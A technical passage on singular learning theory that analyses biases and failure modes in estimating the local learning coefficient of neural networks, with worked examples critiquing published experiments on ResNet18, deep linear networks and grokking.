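Along an eigenvector with Hessian eigenvalue h, the loss is ½h·t² and the sampling density is proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)·t²). This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average excess loss is ½h/(nβh + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

The true contribution to λ is 1/2 for every positive h. The estimate is close to 1/2 only when nβh is much larger than γ. The table uses n = 10⁶ and β = 1/ln n.

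| Curvature h | Contribution with γ = 100 | Contribution with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻² | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 100, a direction with h = 10⁻⁴ is nearly indistinguishable from an exactly flat one. At h = γ/(nβ) ≈ 0.0014, a direction contributes exactly 1/4 to the estimated learning coefficient, which is also the theoretical value for a quartic direction. Localisation also reduces the contribution of a real quartic direction, from 0.25 to 0.22 for a loss of t⁴ with γ = 100.

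Adding up the contributions of all eigenvectors gives

λ̂ ≈ ½·Σ h/(h + γ/(nβ)),

which is half of MacKay's effective dimension, a Bayesian count of the parameters that the data determine. Muta and Imaizumi mention this quantity and note that it never exceeds the Hessian's rank. So for a loss that is quadratic around the minimum, the estimate is at most r/2, whereas the true λ is at least r/2.

### Changing the temperature

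Because the bias depends on nβ, repeating the estimate at several values of β can distinguish the three kinds of direction. The table shows the contribution of a single direction with γ = 100.

| Loss along the direction | nβ = 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t⁴ | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ½·10⁻²·t² | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| ½·10⁻⁴·t² | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.495 |

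As nβ grows, the exactly flat direction's contribution to the learning coefficient stays at 0, the quartic direction's approaches 1/4, and the quadratic directions' each rise to 1/2. Measured only at nβ = 10⁶, the quartic direction and the one with h = 10⁻⁴ would look the same.

A sweep over nβ can only rule out curvature above some threshold. For example, a direction with curvature h = 10⁻⁸ contributes only 0.005 to the learning coefficient at nβ = 10⁸. If a direction has a small curvature h and a t⁴ term, its contribution can stay near 1/4 over part of the sweep, and then climbs to 1/2 once nβ is well above 1/h².

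Random errors in the training targets also limit the sweep. They give a quartic direction a positive or negative curvature of order 1/√n, as the section on quartic directions explained. This curvature matters at loss differences of order 1/n, so the plateau at 1/4 ends around nβ = n, or β = 1. The usual β = 1/ln n is about 14 times smaller than this limit at n = 10⁶. Sampling with the behavioural loss avoids the problem.

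### Many directions at once

In a real network, the sampler returns one estimate for all directions together. The spectrum from the section on small curvature has 1,000 eigenvalues spaced evenly on a log scale from 1 down to 4·10⁻⁴⁴, and its learning coefficient λ is 500. With nβ ≈ 72,400 and γ = 100, the estimate is only about 33.

Other spectra would give almost the same number. λ would be 33 if 66 eigenvalues were large and every other direction were exactly flat, or if 50 eigenvalues were large, 32 directions were quartic and the rest were flat. Enough small eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten can produce any total.

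The rank alone doesn't show which directions are exactly flat, because it depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 10⁻² leaves 47 eigenvalues in this spectrum, so r/2 = 23.5. The estimate of λ is about 10 higher, which could be misread as the contribution of 39 quartic directions. A cut-off of 10⁻⁴ leaves 93 eigenvalues, so r/2 = 46.5, which is larger than the estimate. Since the true λ is at least r/2, the estimate must have missed some curvature. A cut-off of γ/(nβ) leaves 66 eigenvalues, so r/2 = 33 nearly matches the estimate, as if every null direction were exactly flat.

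A sweep over β doesn't fully solve the problem either. For this spectrum, the estimate rises steadily with nβ, as the slope λ(ε) did when ε shrank. Quartic directions with very different coefficients could cause part of such a rise.

We can remove the quadratic directions from the comparison by raising nβ and γ by the same factor, because their contribution depends only on γ/(nβ). If we multiply both by 10, the total for the 1,000 eigenvalues stays at 33, while the contribution of a t⁴ direction, which depends on nβ/γ², falls from 0.22 to 0.17. For the spectrum with 50 large eigenvalues and 32 such quartic directions, the estimate would fall from about 32.0 to 30.4, so the sampling error has to be well below 1.6. The behavioural loss allows nβ to exceed n, and with it a factor of 100 would lower the estimate to about 27.6. The method works as long as the samples stay close enough to w* for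 the quadratic approximation to hold in the quadratic directions.

Another check is to compare λ̂ with ½·Σ h/(h + γ/(nβ)), where h runs over the Hessian's eigenvalues. Both underweight directions of small curvature in the same way, so a difference between them suggests that some directions are not quadratic or that the sampling is faulty.

### How the sampler fails

Along an eigenvector, one Langevin step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηa/2, where a = nβh + γ, and adds noise of variance η. After many steps the variance is

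1/(a·(1 − ηa/4)),

compared with the correct value of 1/a. Large steps therefore make the estimate too high, and if ηa reaches 4 for the largest eigenvalue, the weights diverge. Lau and colleagues report both effects. To detect them, they recommend the average acceptance probability of the Metropolis test, a standard check of whether a proposed step fits the target distribution. It should be between 0.9 and 0.95, and a lower value calls for smaller steps (the paper prints the opposite, evidently by mistake).

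Small steps make the estimate too low if the chain is short, because the variance after T steps from w* has reached only a fraction 1 − exp(−ηaT) of its final value. The largest eigenvalue h₁ limits the step size, so the chain needs many more than h₁/(4h) steps for the variance to approach its final value in a direction with eigenvalue h. If h₁/h is a million, it needs many more than 250,000 steps. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that the estimate can be seriously low even if the loss is rising only slowly.

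Their own runs on large networks were short by this standard. For ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, one set of runs used 3,000 steps with η = 2·10⁻⁷ and γ = 1. If we ignore the extra noise from small batches, a direction with h = 0.25 reached about half its final variance, and one with h = 0.01 reached about 3%. The estimate therefore mainly reflected the number of directions with curvature above roughly 0.25.

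This affects the paper's best-known result, that training ResNet18 with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum gave a lower λ̂ and a higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues interpret the lower values as simpler, more degenerate solutions, but solutions with the same λ and smaller curvature would also have produced them. They don't know the true λ of these networks and compare the values only with each other, but this comparison has the same problem if the networks' curvatures differ.

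Estimates can also be negative, as they were for some of the squares in the toy model of superposition. Lau and colleagues explain that w* may not be a minimum, so that the sampler finds lower losses nearby. A small gradient is enough. If the loss falls along some direction as −g·t with no curvature, that direction contributes

−(nβ)²·g²/γ.

For g = 10⁻⁴, nβ ≈ 72,400 and γ = 100, the error is −0.52, enough to cancel the contribution of one ordinary quadratic direction. Increasing γ shrinks the error but hides more of the small curvatures.

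If localisation is too weak, the sampler can move to a different minimum and estimate the learning coefficient there instead. In the seven-parameter ReLU network, the second unit's outgoing weight is zero at point B, where λ = 2. Only 0.45 away in weight space is a point where that unit is off for every input and λ = 3/2. With γ = 1, the localisation term penalises a move from B to this point by only 0.1 in the exponent, while the larger volume of low-loss weights there favours the move by a factor of order √(nβ) ≈ 270. A long chain started at B would therefore give a value nearer to 3/2. With γ = 100, the penalty is 10, and the chain would mostly stay near B.

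λ̂ also depends on how the weights are scaled, because γ penalises distance in weight space. Rescaling a ReLU unit so that its incoming weights are 10 times larger leaves λ unchanged but divides the curvature along them by 100. A direction with h = 10⁻² then has h = 10⁻⁴, and with γ = 100 its contribution to λ̂ drops from 0.44 to 0.03. Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a small ReLU network by factors covering eight powers of ten and found that the estimate stayed constant, but to make the sampling feasible they adjusted the step size for each layer by hand, using the known scale factor. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right factors in advance.

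Small batches seem to be a lesser problem. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, trained on data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the small-batch estimate agreed with one from a sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its own errors. But this network fitted its data exactly, so every example's gradient was zero at w* and small batches added little noise near it. Both samplers also used γ = 1, so their agreement doesn't show how much bias localisation introduces.

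### Networks with known values

Deep linear networks allow estimates of the learning coefficient to be checked at scale, because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for its value in these networks. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of them, with about a thousand to 100 million weights and up to 40 hidden layers. They gave about half the weight matrices a reduced rank, drew inputs between −10 and 10, and computed the targets from the network itself, without noise. The estimates followed the formula closely over the whole range, both at the weights that generated the data and at weights that stochastic gradient descent had found.

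This is good evidence that the sampler can tell exactly flat directions from strongly curved ones in very large networks, but weaker evidence about small curvature. For the smallest networks, the chains had 10,000 steps with η = 5·10⁻⁷ on 100,000 examples, so a direction needed a curvature of about 0.016 to reach half its final variance. With inputs as large as 10, most of the non-flat directions in these networks probably had far larger curvature. Linear networks also lack the small eigenvalues that come from weakly broken symmetries.

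The formula also gives the smallest λ among all the global minima, whereas the estimate is made at one of them. Lau and colleagues say they don't expect λ to differ much between minima, but they are not certain. It can differ a lot in a small network, as in the linear network with ten outputs above, where λ is 7 at two of the minima and 10.5 at the third. The good agreement between the formula and the estimates suggests that the differences were small in the networks they generated.

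Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive λ for networks that square each hidden unit's input. Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. With d_in inputs, K hidden units and p outputs, each unit has d_in + p weights and one rescaling symmetry. For a generic exact solution that is not too wide, their formula is

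λ = K·(d_in + p − 1)/2.

This equals r/2, and the rescalings are the only null directions. They also prove λ = r/2 for any network replaced by its linear approximation around the initial weights, because its loss is then quadratic near the minimum. For a solution that needs fewer than K distinct units, they use that smaller number instead of K.

They apply the formula to addition modulo a prime p, where the input one-hot encodes two numbers a and b, so d_in = 2p. This gives λ = K·(3p − 1)/2. But the formula misses an exactly flat direction in each hidden unit. The unit computes (w_a + w′_b)², where w and w′ are its weights for the two numbers, so adding a constant to every entry of w and subtracting it from every entry of w′ leaves its output unchanged. The factor 3p − 1 should therefore be 3p − 2.

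The rank bounds rule out the formula's value for their main example, which has p = 53 and K = 1,024. The network has 162,816 weights, and the formula gives λ = 80,896. There are only 53² = 2,809 different inputs, and the loss subtracts each output's average over the examples, which leaves 2,808·53 = 148,824 independent numbers for the network to fit. The rank r can't exceed this, so the upper bound gives

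λ ≤ 148,824/2 + (162,816 − 148,824)/4 = 77,910.

The difference is only about 4%, and their experiments test a different prediction, that λ grows linearly with p and with K. The estimates grew linearly in both cases, but they would also do so if they missed a fixed share of the directions in each unit.

The growth of λ with K doesn't show that wider networks are more than small networks with redundant units added. Cullen and colleagues conclude that it does, on the grounds that redundant units would leave λ unchanged, but an idle unit can still add to λ. If its outgoing weights are zero and its incoming weights are not, changing any of its p outgoing weights changes the outputs at first order, which generically adds p/2. If its incoming weights are zero instead, the loss grows as the fourth power in 2p − 1 directions, which adds about (2p − 1)/4, nearly the same amount. An active unit adds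 about 3p/2. The slope of λ against K could therefore show whether the added units are idle or active, but linear growth alone doesn't.

Muta and Imaizumi compare Hessian spectra with λ̂ for networks with GELU units. They built the networks by hand to compute the zero function, choosing either the incoming or the outgoing weights of each unit in the last hidden layer so that the unit didn't affect the output, and drew the other weights at random. The number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most 2λ̂, with some fluctuations. Because r ≤ 2λ, they suggest using 2λ̂ to decide how many eigenvalues can be treated as zero. But their settings (1,024 inputs and γ = 1) give γ/(nβ) ≈ 0.007, so an eigenvalue below 0.007 contributes less than half of what it should to λ̂. The estimate therefore undercounts small eigenvalues, which are the ones they want to use it to classify.

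The same experiment with ReLU units did not clearly support the inequality, and Muta and Imaizumi point out that ReLU is not analytic. Some units in their networks have incoming weights of zero, which puts them at the kink for every input. With two or more such units, the loss generally has no second derivatives at those parameters, so the Hessian rank isn't well defined.

Cullen and colleagues tracked λ̂ and the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, during training on the modular task. Averaged over 100 runs, both peaked before test accuracy improved and then fell together. After accuracy had levelled off, λ̂ kept falling while the trace rose. They conclude that curvature alone does not capture singular complexity. But the trace can also rise while λ̂ falls when the loss is purely quadratic. For example, if 100 eigenvalues start at 1, and 10 of them grow to 20 while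 the other 90 fall to zero, the trace doubles from 100 to 200, while the rank falls from 100 to 10 and λ̂ from about 50 to 5.
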